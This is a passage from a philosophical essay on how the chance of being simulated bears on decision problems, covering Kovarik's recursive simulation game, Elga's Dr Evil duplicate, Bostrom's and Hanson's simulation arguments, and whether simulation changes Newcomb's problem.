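Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the copies use the device too. Before the real pair acts, it watches a simulated pair, which has first watched another simulated pair, and so on. Each attempt to start a simulation has a small chance of failing, say 1%, so the chain eventually ends. The deepest pair has to act without having seen anything. The pair above sees what that pair did and then acts, and the results pass upwards until the real pair has seen every simulation and chooses. Only the real pair's actions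 determine the payoffs, and those payoffs are the only goal of every program, including the simulated ones.

A program can always count the simulations it has observed, but it can't determine how many pairs are above it. If the chance of refusal is 1%, the program's probability of being real is 1% whether it has observed no simulations or fifty. If it is simulated, the pair above will observe what it does and can respond.

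Suppose the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and that a program that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Both programs follow a rule known as grim trigger, which is to cooperate unless one of the simulations they have watched contains a defection. A program that follows the rule can expect a payoff of 3. If it defects instead, there is a 1% chance that it is real and gets 5, and a 99% chance that later pairs respond by defecting, which gives its real counterpart 1:

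Value of defecting = 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04

Neither program gains by breaking the rule, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. With these payoffs, this holds as long as the device refuses at most half the time.

This is familiar from repeated games, where people who expect to meet again can cooperate because each can punish the other later. Kovarik and colleagues prove that any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in the recursive simulation game as in an infinitely repeated game where each round counts slightly less than the one before.

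The proof matches the deepest simulation with the first round, the pair above it with the second, and so on. If p is the probability that the device agrees to simulate, the real pair corresponds to the first round with probability 1 − p, to the second with probability p(1 − p), and to the third with probability p²(1 − p). These are the weights on those rounds' payoffs in the repeated game. With a 1% chance of refusal, the first round has a weight of 1%, the second 0.99%, and the third about 0.98%. The programs therefore have the same incentives as players in the repeated game, even though they meet only once in reality.

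The equivalence means that the repeated game's bad outcomes are possible here as well as its good ones. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. By the folk theorem, almost any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it to can be an equilibrium when the chance of refusal is small enough. One program could even defect whenever the number of simulations watched was a multiple of ten, and threaten to defect forever unless the other still cooperated in those cases. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to improve outcomes in practice, because people would probably agree to use it only if they expected to do better with it.

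A known limit on the number of simulations would prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the device can never run more than three simulations, a pair that has watched three knows it is real and defects. A pair that has watched two then gains nothing by cooperating, since any pair that has watched more will defect regardless. The same reasoning applies to pairs that have watched one or none.

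Unlike a halfer in Newcomb's problem, a program here usually doesn't need to worry about which belief rule it uses. No two pairs in the same run have watched the same number of simulations when they act, so thirding and double halfing give the same probabilities. Lewisian halfing is an exception, because it favours possible worlds in which the program acts fewer times. The programs also don't have to be alike. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma that Cooper and colleagues discuss, a player's choice is evidence about her twin's, but here a simulated program's choice causally affects its opponent, because the opponent's later counterpart observes it and responds. Followers of both CDT and EDT can therefore accept the reason for cooperating.

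### What the simulator has to be like

The recursive game requires the fewest guesses about the simulator, because the rules available to the programs specify that a device runs simulations, how often it refuses, and what happens to the results. The device never has to give the programs false information. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, Omega has to lie to the simulated chooser about the coin. With transparent boxes, the predictor may have to show the simulated chooser a scene that the real chooser will never see, and you need to know which scenes she shows and how she uses the resulting choices.

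The recursive game could also be played with existing technology. Kovarik and colleagues describe Alice and Bob, who would each give generously to a charity if the other did too. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each of them. Each sends her a program that takes a list of numbers, representing the donations in the simulations below, and returns an amount to give. Cecile runs the recursive simulation and donates the amounts that the top-level programs return. If her computer is secure, a program that receives only a list of numbers can't detect whether the amount it returns will actually be donated.

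If the programs had to make the donations from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues think the task plausibly becomes much harder the more a program interacts with the outside world. Omega would have to stage a whole conversation for a human being, including everything that person might notice or remember.

Someone could avoid these demands by not requiring an actual simulation. On this view, whenever it matters what you would do if you saw something, a version of you exists who sees it, and you might be that version. CDT, EDT and updateless decision theory would then agree in all these problems, if you care equally about every version's results. But you could never fully rely on your observations in such problems, because an empty box or a coin showing tails might be part of a case that someone was only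 considering.

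## Simulations made for reasons other than prediction

The simulators in the problems so far want to find out what someone will do, and the rules of each problem state how the simulated choice affects the result. People might also make copies to threaten someone or to study their own history. The chance that you are such a copy can give you a reason to act differently, but only if you have some idea of how the copy's maker will respond to what you do. Someone making a threat has to tell you this, but if our whole world is a simulation, nobody has told us anything about the people who run it.

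### A duplicate as a threat

Dr Evil, whose duplicate Adlam discusses, first appeared in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). He is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF). The PDF has made a duplicate of Dr Evil, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr Evil, including reading the same letter. The PDF will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise. Dr Evil knows that the PDF never sends false or misleading messages.

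The letter opens with "Dear Sir" and includes an apology for not using a name, so everything in it is true whichever of the two is reading. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, Omega had to lie to the simulated chooser about the coin.

Elga argues that Dr Evil should think it equally likely that he is Dup, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. If d is the probability that he is Dup, and he cares only about what happens to himself, then:

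Gain from surrendering = d × harm of torture − (1 − d) × value of his plans

If torture would be nine times as bad for him as giving up his plans, he should surrender whenever d is above 10%. This holds under both CDT and EDT, because the other reader's choice doesn't affect him.

The duplicate, Dup, is part of the case as Elga states it, and without him there would be no threat. So Elga's case avoids an objection that a reader might make to a simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem, which is that the chooser has been added to a traditional story that mentions only a predictor.

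The threat also depends on self-interest. Unlike the simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem, Dup doesn't have to care about anyone else to have a reason to surrender, because his own choice determines whether the PDF tortures him. If Dr Evil cared only about destroying the Earth, he should ignore the letter, since nothing Dup does can affect the bomb.

Before the PDF made the duplicate, a selfish Dr Evil might have resolved never to give in to such letters. Elga imagines him reasoning that he is sure he is Dr Evil and doesn't care what happens to any copies. The possibility of being a copy later gives him a reason to abandon that plan, whereas in Newcomb's problem it gives a follower of CDT a reason to carry out the best advance plan.

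### Whether the two readers are equally likely

Under Elga's indifference principle, you should give similar predicaments equal probability. A predicament is a complete description of the world together with a particular person and time in it. Two predicaments are similar if they belong to the same possible world and nobody could tell them apart from the inside. Elga rejects as absurd a stronger principle that would also cover indistinguishable predicaments in different possible worlds, because it would make you as confident that you are a brain in a vat as that you are living your ordinary life.

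To defend his principle, he describes a man called Al. While Al is asleep, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

1. His probability for heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10%, since the researchers make the duplicate either way.
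3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should still be 10%.

The second claim implies that "tails and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al", and the third implies that "tails and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 45% each, which leaves 5% for each heads possibility. So he is as likely to be the duplicate as to be Al.

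The third claim is the controversial one. To support it, Elga supposes that the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails, and put the other in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that the either-or statement in the third claim is true. But Al knew beforehand that someone would wake up feeling just like this, so Elga thinks that waking gives him no evidence about the coin. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that this reasoning is circular, because it is justified only if you already assume the indifference principle. If Al trusted his memories enough to be 90% sure that he was Al, learning the either-or statement would raise his probability for heads from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he already considers the two identities equally likely.

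Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, accepts that Dr Evil should treat the two possibilities alike, but not that he should give each a probability of one half. Weatherson distinguishes risk from uncertainty. You face a risk when you have good reason to assign a particular probability, as with a fair roulette wheel, and uncertainty when you don't, as with the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson represents uncertain beliefs by ranges of probabilities. Dr Evil could give each possibility a range of 20% to 80%, which favours neither.

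Weatherson also thinks that Al can become uncertain about the coin when he wakes. He compares Al to Jane, who knows that her neighbour Mack rolls a fair die to pick one of the six horses in a race, but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the die landed on two if and only if horse number two won. She no longer has good reason to give that roll a probability of exactly one sixth, because it now depends on something she knows nothing about. Al likewise learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. This reply is consistent, but it means that Al can foresee giving up a well-founded probability of 10% without gaining any evidence for heads or tails.

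Weatherson also objects that, with infinitely many duplicates, indifference violates countable additivity, a standard rule for adding up the probabilities of separate possibilities. If each duplicate has a serial number she can't see, indifference gives every number a probability of zero, although she is certain to have one of them. This counts against the principle in general, but the problem doesn't arise for Dr Evil, who has only one duplicate.

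He may have to surrender even if Weatherson is right. If torture is nine times as bad as giving up his plans, every probability between 20% and 80% favours surrendering. But a range from 0% to 100% would also treat the two possibilities alike, and with that range neither choice is clearly better.

Elga was uneasy about his conclusion because it could lead to what he calls a brain race. Dr Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state of mind as him and all facing torture if they surrendered. With 300 of them, 302 minds would be reading the letter, and surrendering would bring torture on 300 and save one. The PDF could respond by making thousands of brains that faced torture if they refused, and Dr Evil could then make millions of his own. If the numbers on each side were equal, the threats would cancel out, and Dr Evil should keep his battlestation.

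### Bostrom's simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to think you may be simulated even if you have received no such letter. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three claims is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become technologically mature.
2. Almost no mature civilisations are interested in running simulations of people like their ancestors.
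3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

He assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a brain would be conscious. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that become mature, i the fraction of those that are interested, and N the average number of simulations of its history that each interested civilisation runs. Then:

Fraction of people who are simulated = (f × i × N) / (f × i × N + 1)

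N could be very large. Bostrom estimates that one planet-sized computer could simulate every thought humans have ever had using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. Suppose that only 1% of civilisations become mature, only 1% of those are interested in running simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a million. The fraction is then 100/101, or about 99%.

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from this fraction to your own probability of being simulated. If you know what fraction of people are simulated, and nothing about your experiences suggests which group you belong to, that fraction should be your probability. Unlike Elga, he doesn't require the other people's experiences to be indistinguishable from yours. He compares being simulated to having a certain sequence of junk DNA. If you know that 30% of people have the sequence,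 and it has no noticeable effects, you should think there is a 30% chance that you have it, however different those people are from you.

Bostrom recommends dividing your confidence roughly evenly among the three claims, which makes the probability that you are simulated about one third. But that probability does little to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because people who simulated all of human history would probably have no real box to fill.

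Bostrom thinks that being simulated would have few practical implications, and that the best guide to how the simulators have set up our world is ordinary empirical study of it. He allows that they might reward or punish us, perhaps in an afterlife. Nobody could be sure of living at the bottom level of reality, so even the people who did would have a reason to behave well. He gives an example in a newspaper article, *The Simulation Argument*. If you thought the simulator might be a devout descendant of today's Christian fundamentalists, you might expect rewards and punishments by Christian standards. Without grounds for expecting one kind of simulation rather than another, you have to rely on ordinary methods.

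### Advice for people who may be simulated

Hanson's *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) responds to an early draft of Bostrom's paper with much bolder advice. He argues that you should weigh an act's consequences in every world you might live in, so even a small probability of being simulated should affect your decisions if you care about what the act would do in a simulation. To guess those effects, Hanson, an economist, considers why people make simulations today. He expects some future simulations to be made for research and perhaps the vast majority for entertainment. Many would cover only a small place for a short time, because simulating detail takes a lot of computing power.

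Hanson's main example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for one guest from the future. If you were a simulated person there and wanted to live as long as possible, you should make sure that the guest wasn't bored and that nobody left. You would have less reason to save for retirement, because you would never retire. More generally, he recommends living more for today, caring less about other people, being entertaining, and keeping the famous people around you happy, since a visitor from the future may be playing one of them.

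He suggests caring less about others because simple programs may be standing in for some of them. People in a simulated crowd, for example, might only move and mumble like film extras. Bostrom's paper contains a good reply, which is that most simulated people would live in single-mind simulations only if there were about 100 billion times as many of those as full simulations of human history. The same reasoning applies to simulated parties. A billion of them with 50 conscious guests each would contain 50 billion people, half as many as one full simulation of the 100 billion humans in Bostrom's estimate. So even if small simulations are far more common than large ones, you may still be more likely to live in a large one, where other people are as conscious as you are.

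Hanson admits that you can't know you are at a party held for one particular guest. He claims only that you can draw practical conclusions to the extent that the possible simulations, on average, shift your decisions in the same direction. Hal Finney wrote to him that everything depended on the simulators' motives, and that the world seemed to be getting more interesting, which suggested that the simulation was not about to end. Hanson agreed that motives were a concern but said we should do the best we can with the predictions we trust most. He added that someone visiting a party might end the simulation when the party got boring, however interesting the rest of the world was.

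You could take such possibilities into account without accepting Bostrom's argument. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2017) defends giving about 1% probability to all radically sceptical scenarios combined, including dreams, simulations and strange cosmological possibilities, and argues that this can reasonably affect what you do. At 1%, an act that leaves you worse off in ordinary life is worth doing only if its benefit in the sceptical scenarios is more than 99 times the loss. Those scenarios also have to favour the same act, and a dream and a simulation might give you reasons to do opposite things.

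### When opposite hypotheses cancel out

If we live in a simulation, publishing a popular book arguing that we do could affect whether the simulation continues. Hanson considers the possibility that simulators end a simulation when enough people in it become confident that they are simulated. He also suggests that if many people in the simulators' own history said they were probably simulated, a world where too few people say so might match that history poorly, and the simulators might end it.

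Let p be the probability that publishing would cause the simulators to end your world, and q the probability that it would prevent them from doing so. If the survival of your world is worth 1,000,000 units to you and the ordinary benefit of publishing is worth 500, then:

Gain from publishing = 500 + (q − p) × 1,000,000

| Publishing would end the world (p) | Publishing would save the world (q) | Gain from publishing |
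|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | +500 |
| 30% | 30% | +500 |
| 1.1% | 1% | −500 |
| 1% | 1.1% | +1,500 |

When the stakes match, equal values of p and q cancel out however large they are, as the two kinds of simulation did with the transparent boxes. But if p is larger than q by more than 0.05 percentage points, the risk outweighs the ordinary benefit. Unequal stakes can have the same effect. If both probabilities were 1% but the world you might save was worth only 900,000 units, because it would have ended sooner anyway, the gain would again be −500.

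Setting p and q exactly equal is also hard to justify. Elga's indifference principle applies only within a single possible world, and Bostrom's covers only which observer you are. Neither implies that two hypotheses about the simulators' aims are equally likely just because you can't choose between them. Weatherson's distinction is more persuasive here than it was for Dr Evil, because nothing we know supports a precise probability for what unknown simulators want. If p and q could each be anywhere from 0% to 2%, the gain from publishing could range from −19,500 to +20,500.

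So exact cancellation is a special case, and ignorance doesn't guarantee it. But if you have no reason to think either p or q is larger, the ordinary benefit is the only consideration that clearly favours one option. That is a sensible reason to publish, and it leads to much the same behaviour as Bostrom's advice to rely on ordinary methods.

If the simulator is a predictor or is making a threat, you don't have to estimate its aims, because you already know how it will respond.

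Evidence about simulators in general might also change the balance. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that probably every civilisation goes through a stage of wondering whether it is simulated, including the one that runs the simulations. Simulators can't panic every time this happens, just as they can't panic every time a simulated world develops science or religion. If that is right, p is low and your book is probably safe.

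### Starting a simulation inside a simulation

Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, warns that simulators might shut down a simulation if the people in it run simulations of their own. The computers at the bottom level would have to do all the extra work, and if the people in those new simulations started more, the demand for computing power could grow without limit. Programmers today usually stop a program that behaves like this. The simulators could instead change the simulated people so that they never wanted to run simulations, but that would make them less useful for research into what real people would have done.

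Greene illustrates the danger with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to run millions of simulations of her past life. To prevent simulations within simulations, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to run it. Margaret values running the program at +1 if she is real and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it at 0 either way. She should therefore run it only if she is more likely to be real than simulated.

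If she runs the program, the real Margaret has probably run it too, so nearly all Margarets are simulated. EDT recommends against running it for this reason. Under CDT, her best choice depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to run the program, she is probably simulated and would do better not to. If she expects not to run it, she can infer that the real Margaret hasn't run it either, so no simulations exist and running it is safe. Greene notes that some causal decision theorists conclude that CDT recommends neither act in such cases. A thirder could settle on a random policy. If the program creates exactly a million simulations, each Margaret could run it with a probability of one in a million. The expected number of simulated Margarets would then be one, so she would be as likely to be real as simulated, and neither act would be better.

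Margaret knows what the program does to simulated Margarets because she wrote it. We don't know how our own simulators, if there are any, would respond to what we do. Greene argues that we shouldn't need to know, because running an experiment is irrational unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a giant implosion, he says, they would have needed extreme benefits to justify continuing. By this standard, a speculative link between our acts and the simulators' response could be reason enough for us to stop.

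A precautionary rule this strict would forbid both running experiments to detect whether our world is simulated and not running them. Greene thinks that such experiments might lead the simulators to end our world. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, reply that the simulators might be especially interested in worlds that discover they are simulated, particularly if the simulators suspect that they are simulated themselves. The simulators might even end worlds that seemed unlikely to make this discovery. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham also expect the discovery to change little in everyday life. People would still have to deal with climate change and wars, so a simulation made to study such things would remain useful.

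Greene's warning about running our own simulations is harder to answer in this way, because the extra computing uses resources whatever the simulators want to learn. The opposite hypothesis needs simulators with a reason to use those resources. In an exchange with Hanson, Robert Bradbury suggested that simulators might want to see how civilisations cope with their most dangerous period of technological change. They would have to keep a simulation going past the point where its people began running simulations of their own. But unless these simulators had unlimited computing power, they would still have to stop the nesting at some point.

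## Whether the simulation can be ruled out by stipulation

The most common reply to the simulation argument is to stipulate that you aren't being simulated. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that a perfectly honest Omega could tell you that you are the real person and that it has already finished with the simulation. You would then know that your choice couldn't affect the opaque box, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Another reader pointed out that an honest Omega can't have said this to the simulated chooser, so its prediction comes from watching someone in different circumstances.

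Assuring you that you are not simulated creates a problem whether or not the simulated chooser hears the same assurance. If she does, it is false in her case, so hearing it doesn't help you tell which chooser you are. If she doesn't, the predictor needs some reason to think that she will choose as the real chooser does.

### When both choosers hear the assurance

Suppose the predictor tells both the simulated chooser and the real one that they are not simulated. You would hear this whichever one you were, so it doesn't change the odds that you are the simulation. If those odds were even before, one-boxing still gains $499,500 under CDT.

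The standard problem already contains an assurance of this kind. *Omega lies*, a short LessWrong post, points out that a simulated chooser is told Omega has made its decision before it has, and *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* includes this falsehood as a step in the predictor's procedure. If you can't rely on that statement to show that you are real, you can't rely on a second statement from the same speaker either.

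Some readers defend Omega's honesty by saying that only a simulated Omega tells the lie, or that lying to a simulation doesn't count. Either defence might clear Omega, but both make the assurance useless to you. You could trust it only if you already knew that the real Omega was speaking, in the first case, or that you weren't a simulation, in the second.

An honest predictor could instead tell both choosers, "Either I am simulating you to see what you will do, or this is real and I have made my prediction." Like the letter to Dr Evil, this statement is true whichever chooser hears it, and it leaves you as uncertain as before about whether you are simulated.

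You might not know what this predictor says to the people she simulates. Let q be the probability that a simulated chooser would hear the assurance too, and suppose you start from even odds. After you hear it, your probability of being simulated is q/(1 + q), and under CDT:

Gain from one-boxing = (q × 1,000,000 − 1,000) / (1 + q)

Two-boxing is better only if you are more than 99.9% sure that the predictor doesn't give simulated choosers this assurance. If you think there is a 1% chance that she does, one-boxing is better by about $8,911.

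### When only the real chooser hears it

If you are that sure, the predictor simulates people who haven't heard the assurance and uses the results to predict people who have. Take 100 people, of whom 40 always take one box, 40 always take both, and 20 follow CDT and want the real chooser to get as much money as possible. The CDT followers take one box when they may be simulated and both when they know they are real.

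| | Choice in the simulation | Real choice | Prediction | Real chooser receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who always take one box | One box | One box | Right | $1,000,000 |
| 40 who always take both | Both | Both | Right | $1,000 |
| 20 who follow CDT | One box | Both | Wrong | $1,001,000 |

The predictor is right about 80 people out of 100. She is right about all 40 who really take one box, but only 40 of the 60 who take both. She is wrong about every follower of CDT, the theory the problem is meant to count against.

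A follower of CDT who understands the arrangement can work out, before she chooses, that the box is full. Like Cassandra's contestant, who could tell that her box was empty, she isn't facing a proper Newcomb problem. EDT also recommends taking both boxes once you know the million is there.

The predictor could try to correct for the assurance. She might notice that someone follows CDT, work out that such people take both boxes when they know they are real, and leave the box empty whatever the simulated chooser did. That would restore her accuracy, but the simulated choice would no longer affect the box. She would be predicting from the fact that the person follows CDT, which she could have done without running the simulation.

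### Stipulating it from outside the story

A philosopher might object that nobody in the story has to give an assurance, because whoever writes the thought experiment can stipulate that the chooser is real and knows it.

We can stipulate that the participant is real and that she feels certain of it, but it is harder to make her certainty reasonable. Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem require participants to have evidence about the setup that they consider strong enough to ignore the possibility of error. This idealisation is usually sensible, because the chance of error is small. But if the predictor always runs a conscious simulation with experiences like hers, one of the two people who have those experiences is wrong about being real.

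Someone who thinks really seeing a room gives you better evidence than seeming to see one could still say that the real chooser's certainty counts as knowledge. Under CDT, she should then take both boxes. The simulated chooser is equally certain and also takes both, so the predictor is right and the real box is empty. This version keeps the traditional result, but it depends on a disputed theory of evidence.

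If you read Neal's condition about evidence strictly, a chooser who doubts whether the predictor has filled the real boxes isn't in a Newcomb problem, and Neal thinks you then have to give up nearly perfect predictors. A defender of the stipulation therefore does better to specify a prediction method that doesn't produce a second chooser with the same evidence.

### Genes and questionnaires

If the predictor looks only at your genes, it doesn't simulate your choice, so you can be told that you are real without a simulation being told the same thing falsely. CDT then recommends taking both boxes. Cooper and colleagues add that if the prediction depends on your DNA at birth, CDT also recommends planning to take both boxes, whenever in your life you make the plan. A resolution made the day before the game can't change your DNA, so CDT's best act and its best advance plan don't conflict as they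 usually do.

The difficulty is accuracy, particularly for people who think carefully. Neal discusses a story by the philosopher John Pollock in which two variants of a gene incline people towards one box or two but don't determine what they choose after reflection. If everyone who reasons well takes both boxes and half of them carry the one-box variant, they receive $501,000 on average. Pollock used this figure to answer the complaint that two-boxers end up poor. Neal replies that if rational two-boxers don't expect to find the opaque box empty, they aren't facing Newcomb's problem. The gene would have to predict their considered choices, not just their first impressions.

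A questionnaire has a similar weakness. Neal tries to repair the story of Cassandra by making the philosophy student a newcomer who used to be a military intelligence officer and hasn't heard what her classmates think. She can no longer deduce that the box is empty, but she may decide that someone with her background is an unusual philosophy student, and that Cassandra's record with the others is weak evidence about her. If a predictor is right 90% of the time, anyone can suspect that they are among the 10% it gets wrong. That is harder to believe if the predictor is wrong about only 0.01% of people, but Neal thinks a predictor that accurate would need a simulation.

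These methods don't need to be very accurate, since EDT and CDT disagree at any accuracy above 50.05%. One LessWrong reader proposed replacing Omega with a clever human who has a record of 1,000 predictions. She was right about 630 of the 700 people who took one box and 270 of the 300 who took both, which is 90% in each group. The record alone doesn't rule out simulation, because it doesn't show how she makes her predictions. If we also stipulate that she uses a questionnaire and that her record holds for people like you, simulation is ruled out, and EDT and CDT disagree as before.

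### A simulation too coarse to have experiences

The predictor might run a simulation that is detailed enough to be useful but too crude to be conscious. As with a zombie, CDT then recommends taking both boxes, provided you put the chance that the simulation has experiences like yours below about 0.2%.

Two LessWrong readers argued over whether such a simulation could predict well. Their example was a brilliant psychologist who is right 99% of the time. One reader thought she was probably simulating you imperfectly in her own mind, as everybody does when guessing what other people will do. The other answered that the person she imagines may never wonder whether he is imaginary, in which case you can tell you aren't him as soon as you ask yourself the question. The first reader replied that imagining someone who never asks the question would be a poor way to predict a person whose choice depends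 on it.

That reply assumes that the psychologist can take account of a thought only by reproducing it. She might know that the question will occur to you, and what you will conclude, without anyone in her head wondering about anything. In another LessWrong discussion, a programmer gave the example of a short function that does a great deal of arithmetic in two nested loops and then returns the number 42. Anyone who can read the function can predict its output without running it.

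His critics said that this works only because the arithmetic is irrelevant to the answer, whereas a decision about Newcomb's boxes draws on much of a person's mind. How much it draws on depends on the person. A lifelong defender of two-boxing may think about many things in front of the boxes and then do what he has always said he would do. A coarse simulation can predict him because his principles determine his choice, just as the last line of the program determines its answer. Aaronson's letter-counter has no such principle, so a coarse simulation would probably get him wrong about half the time. Such a simulation is therefore most accurate for people with settled views, including most of those who have published arguments about the problem.

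The psychologist might also tell you that she can't build a convincing copy of you, because she doesn't know enough about things like your job. You check your memories of work and find that they fit together. The first reader replied that a simulated chooser doesn't have to carry out the check, because the simulator can insert the thought that everything is consistent. But if you can't trust yourself to have checked your memories, you can't trust yourself to have understood the rules or compared the payoffs either. That possibility undermines one-boxing as much as two-boxing, so it isn't a good reason to prefer either.

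Some one-boxers don't need the simulation to be detailed. According to *notes on can you control the past*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it is more accurate to identify you with your decision algorithm, a much smaller fragment of you that can run in many more places than the whole person. A predictor who doesn't simulate all of you may still run that fragment, so your choice can affect what happens after it runs. This view resembles functional decision theory, and it gives you a reason to take one box even if you are certain that you are the real chooser. CDT as most philosophers understand it doesn't identify you with the fragment, so it still recommends taking both boxes.

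### A visible mark

The simulation could be as detailed and conscious as you like if a mark distinguished it from reality. For example, the wall could be blue in the simulated room and red in the real one, and everyone could know this. The predictor has to supply the mark because the chooser can't make one herself, just as Aaronson's chooser couldn't prove he was real by pinching himself.

The prediction remains accurate if the colour doesn't affect how many boxes people take. Cooper and colleagues distinguish exact copies, who have the same observations as you, from copies in a weaker sense, who only act as you do. The mark turns an exact copy into one of the weaker kind. If you see red and know what it means, you know that you are real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes even though your copy took the same number as you will.

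But the people who ignore the colour can't be following CDT, at least if they care about the real chooser's money. A follower of CDT takes one box when she sees blue and both when she sees red, so the predictor is wrong about her, as she was when only the real chooser heard the assurance. Neal allows a few eccentric participants to fall outside his conditions, but he says the problem isn't valid if the conditions fail for people who follow one of the theories it is meant to test. By that standard, a mark that everyone understands makes a poor test of CDT. (If the simulated chooser cares only about herself, the blue wall tells her that nothing she does matters to her. CDT then gives her no advice, and her choice is a poor basis for any prediction.)

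The predictor could make the mark harmless by keeping its meaning secret. You would see a red wall but not know whether real rooms are red or blue. Your copy's choice would probably match yours, but you would again have even odds of being the copy, and CDT would recommend one box.

She could also lie about the colours, telling the simulated chooser that blue means real and the real chooser that red does. Both would then believe they were real, and she could expect their choices to match. But once you suspect this, being told that your colour is the real one is no better evidence than being told that you are real, because your copy is told the same thing.

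### Whether the argument evades the problem

The reader who proposed the honest Omega complained more broadly that the simulation argument resembles a common response to the trolley problem, in which you can switch a runaway train from a track where it would kill three people to one where it would kill one. Some people say they would shout to the three to get off the track. If told that the three are too far away, they say they would run closer first. They are treating a question about values as a puzzle with a clever way out.

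The defender of the argument denied that he was trying to avoid the problem. He had asked how anyone could predict him, decided that simulation was the most likely answer, and then worked out what CDT would recommend. Another critic told him that his objection was "beside the point", because Newcomb's problem is about whether the causes of accurate predictions should count in a decision, and the rest is "window dressing". He answered that the prediction is central to the problem, and that if every possible way of predicting accurately gave a follower of CDT a reason to take one box, Newcomb's problem would pose no difficulty for CDT.

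As the discussion went on, the critic added stipulations. The psychologist of genius now denied using simulation, a 99% reliable lie detector supported her, and the prizes fell to $10 and $10,000. The defender then accepted that she probably used statistics, but said he would still take one box, because his choice would go into her records and make her more likely to reward people like him. Asked what he would do if he were more selfish, he admitted that he couldn't see CDT working in that case. He had earlier said the same about a predictor with 55% accuracy. So the two agreed about what CDT recommends for each method of prediction, but disagreed about which method the original story suggests.

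In 2009 the blogger Scott Alexander proposed a rule called the least convenient possible world, meant to stop people from evading thought experiments. He had asked a friend whether a doctor should kill a healthy traveller and use his organs to save ten patients. The friend said that the patients' bodies would reject the organs, which was correct but let him avoid saying whether the killing would be right. Alexander's advice is to imagine the world in which your excuse fails and decide what you would do there. You may reject an argument's basis entirely. If you instead accept it but say that a particular fact stops it from applying to the real world, you should be ready to say what follows if that fact changes.

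Under the rule, a follower of CDT who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because she may be simulated must also say what she would do if the predictor used a questionnaire. Neal does this when he says that you should then take both boxes. Someone who only answers that the predictor must be a simulator breaks the rule.

The rule applies equally to people who want to rule simulation out. For a two-boxer who relies on the boxes already being full, the inconvenient world is the one where the predictor runs a conscious simulation and she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real chooser. Stipulating that she is real avoids the question, much as the friend's remark about organ rejection did.

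The rule also has a limit when the predictor is extremely accurate. Alexander could make all the organs compatible because the moral question doesn't depend on tissue types. You can likewise remove the simulation from a story about a predictor who is right 90% of the time and leave everything else as it was. If Neal is right about accuracy, you can't do this with a predictor who is right 99.99% of the time about every kind of person, because nothing else would make her so reliable. A critic who removes the simulation then has to explain her accuracy some other way or accept a less accurate predictor. EDT and CDT still disagree about the less accurate predictor, but she lacks the near-certainty that leads many people to take one box.

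## When the possibility of simulation makes it a different problem

Whether someone who may be simulated faces Newcomb's problem or a different one matters to people who use Newcomb's problem as evidence about decision theories, though she doesn't need to know the answer to decide which boxes to take. If her problem is different, CDT's advice to her doesn't answer the complaint that CDT leaves its followers poor in Newcomb's problem.

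To settle this, we need a standard for when two descriptions describe the same decision problem. We could require that they share the same payoffs and accuracy, or the same beliefs about what the chooser's act can cause, or only the same written story with its gaps filled in reasonably.

### The same payoffs and accuracy

Suppose one predictor simulates people and another gives them a questionnaire, and each is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Someone who saw only the predictions, the choices and the winnings couldn't tell the two predictors apart. If Newcomb's problem is defined only by its payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, simulation doesn't change it.

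But this standard also treats some clearly different decisions as the same. In Schmidtz and Wright's example, the smoker could have the same payoffs and see the same correlation between smoking and cancer whether smoking causes cancer or a gene causes both. Most people would want to know which is true before deciding whether to smoke.

Even a follower of EDT, who ignores causes, needs to know how the predictor makes her prediction, as well as the payoffs and her accuracy. If she is right exactly half the time, EDT recommends taking both boxes when she uses a questionnaire but only one when she runs a conscious simulation, because you may be the simulation. At 99% accuracy the difference is easy to miss, because EDT favors one-boxing either way, by $979,000 with the questionnaire and $989,010 with the simulation.

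### A definition without mechanisms or observations

Cooper and colleagues use a formal definition that comes close to this standard. They specify the situations that can arise, what follows from each act in each situation, and the final payoffs. They also include any parts of the world whose behaviour varies with yours, such as a predictor or a twin. A dependence function states how that behaviour varies with your policy, without saying by what mechanism. For a predictor who is right 75% of the time, it could be:

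Probability of forecasting one-boxing = 0.25 + 0.5 × p

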